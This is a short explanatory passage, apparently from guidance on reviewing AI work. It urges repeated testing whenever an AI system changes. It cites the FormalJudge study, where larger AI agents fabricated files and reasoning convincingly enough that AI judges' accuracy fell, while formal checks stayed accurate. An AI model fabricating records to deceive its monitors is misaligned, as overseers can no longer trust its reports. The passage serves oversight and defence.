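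The reviewer should repeat these tests whenever the AI system changes, because a more capable system may deceive him more convincingly. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested AI judges on records of AI agents at work, half of them deceptive, using judges and agents of four sizes from the same model family. The judges became substantially less accurate as the agents got larger, because larger agents fabricated files and reasoning more convincingly. A small judge that used formal checks remained accurate even with the largest agents. The repeated tests should include faulty repairs written by the new version, since the reviewer may have learned to spot only the old version's mistakes.
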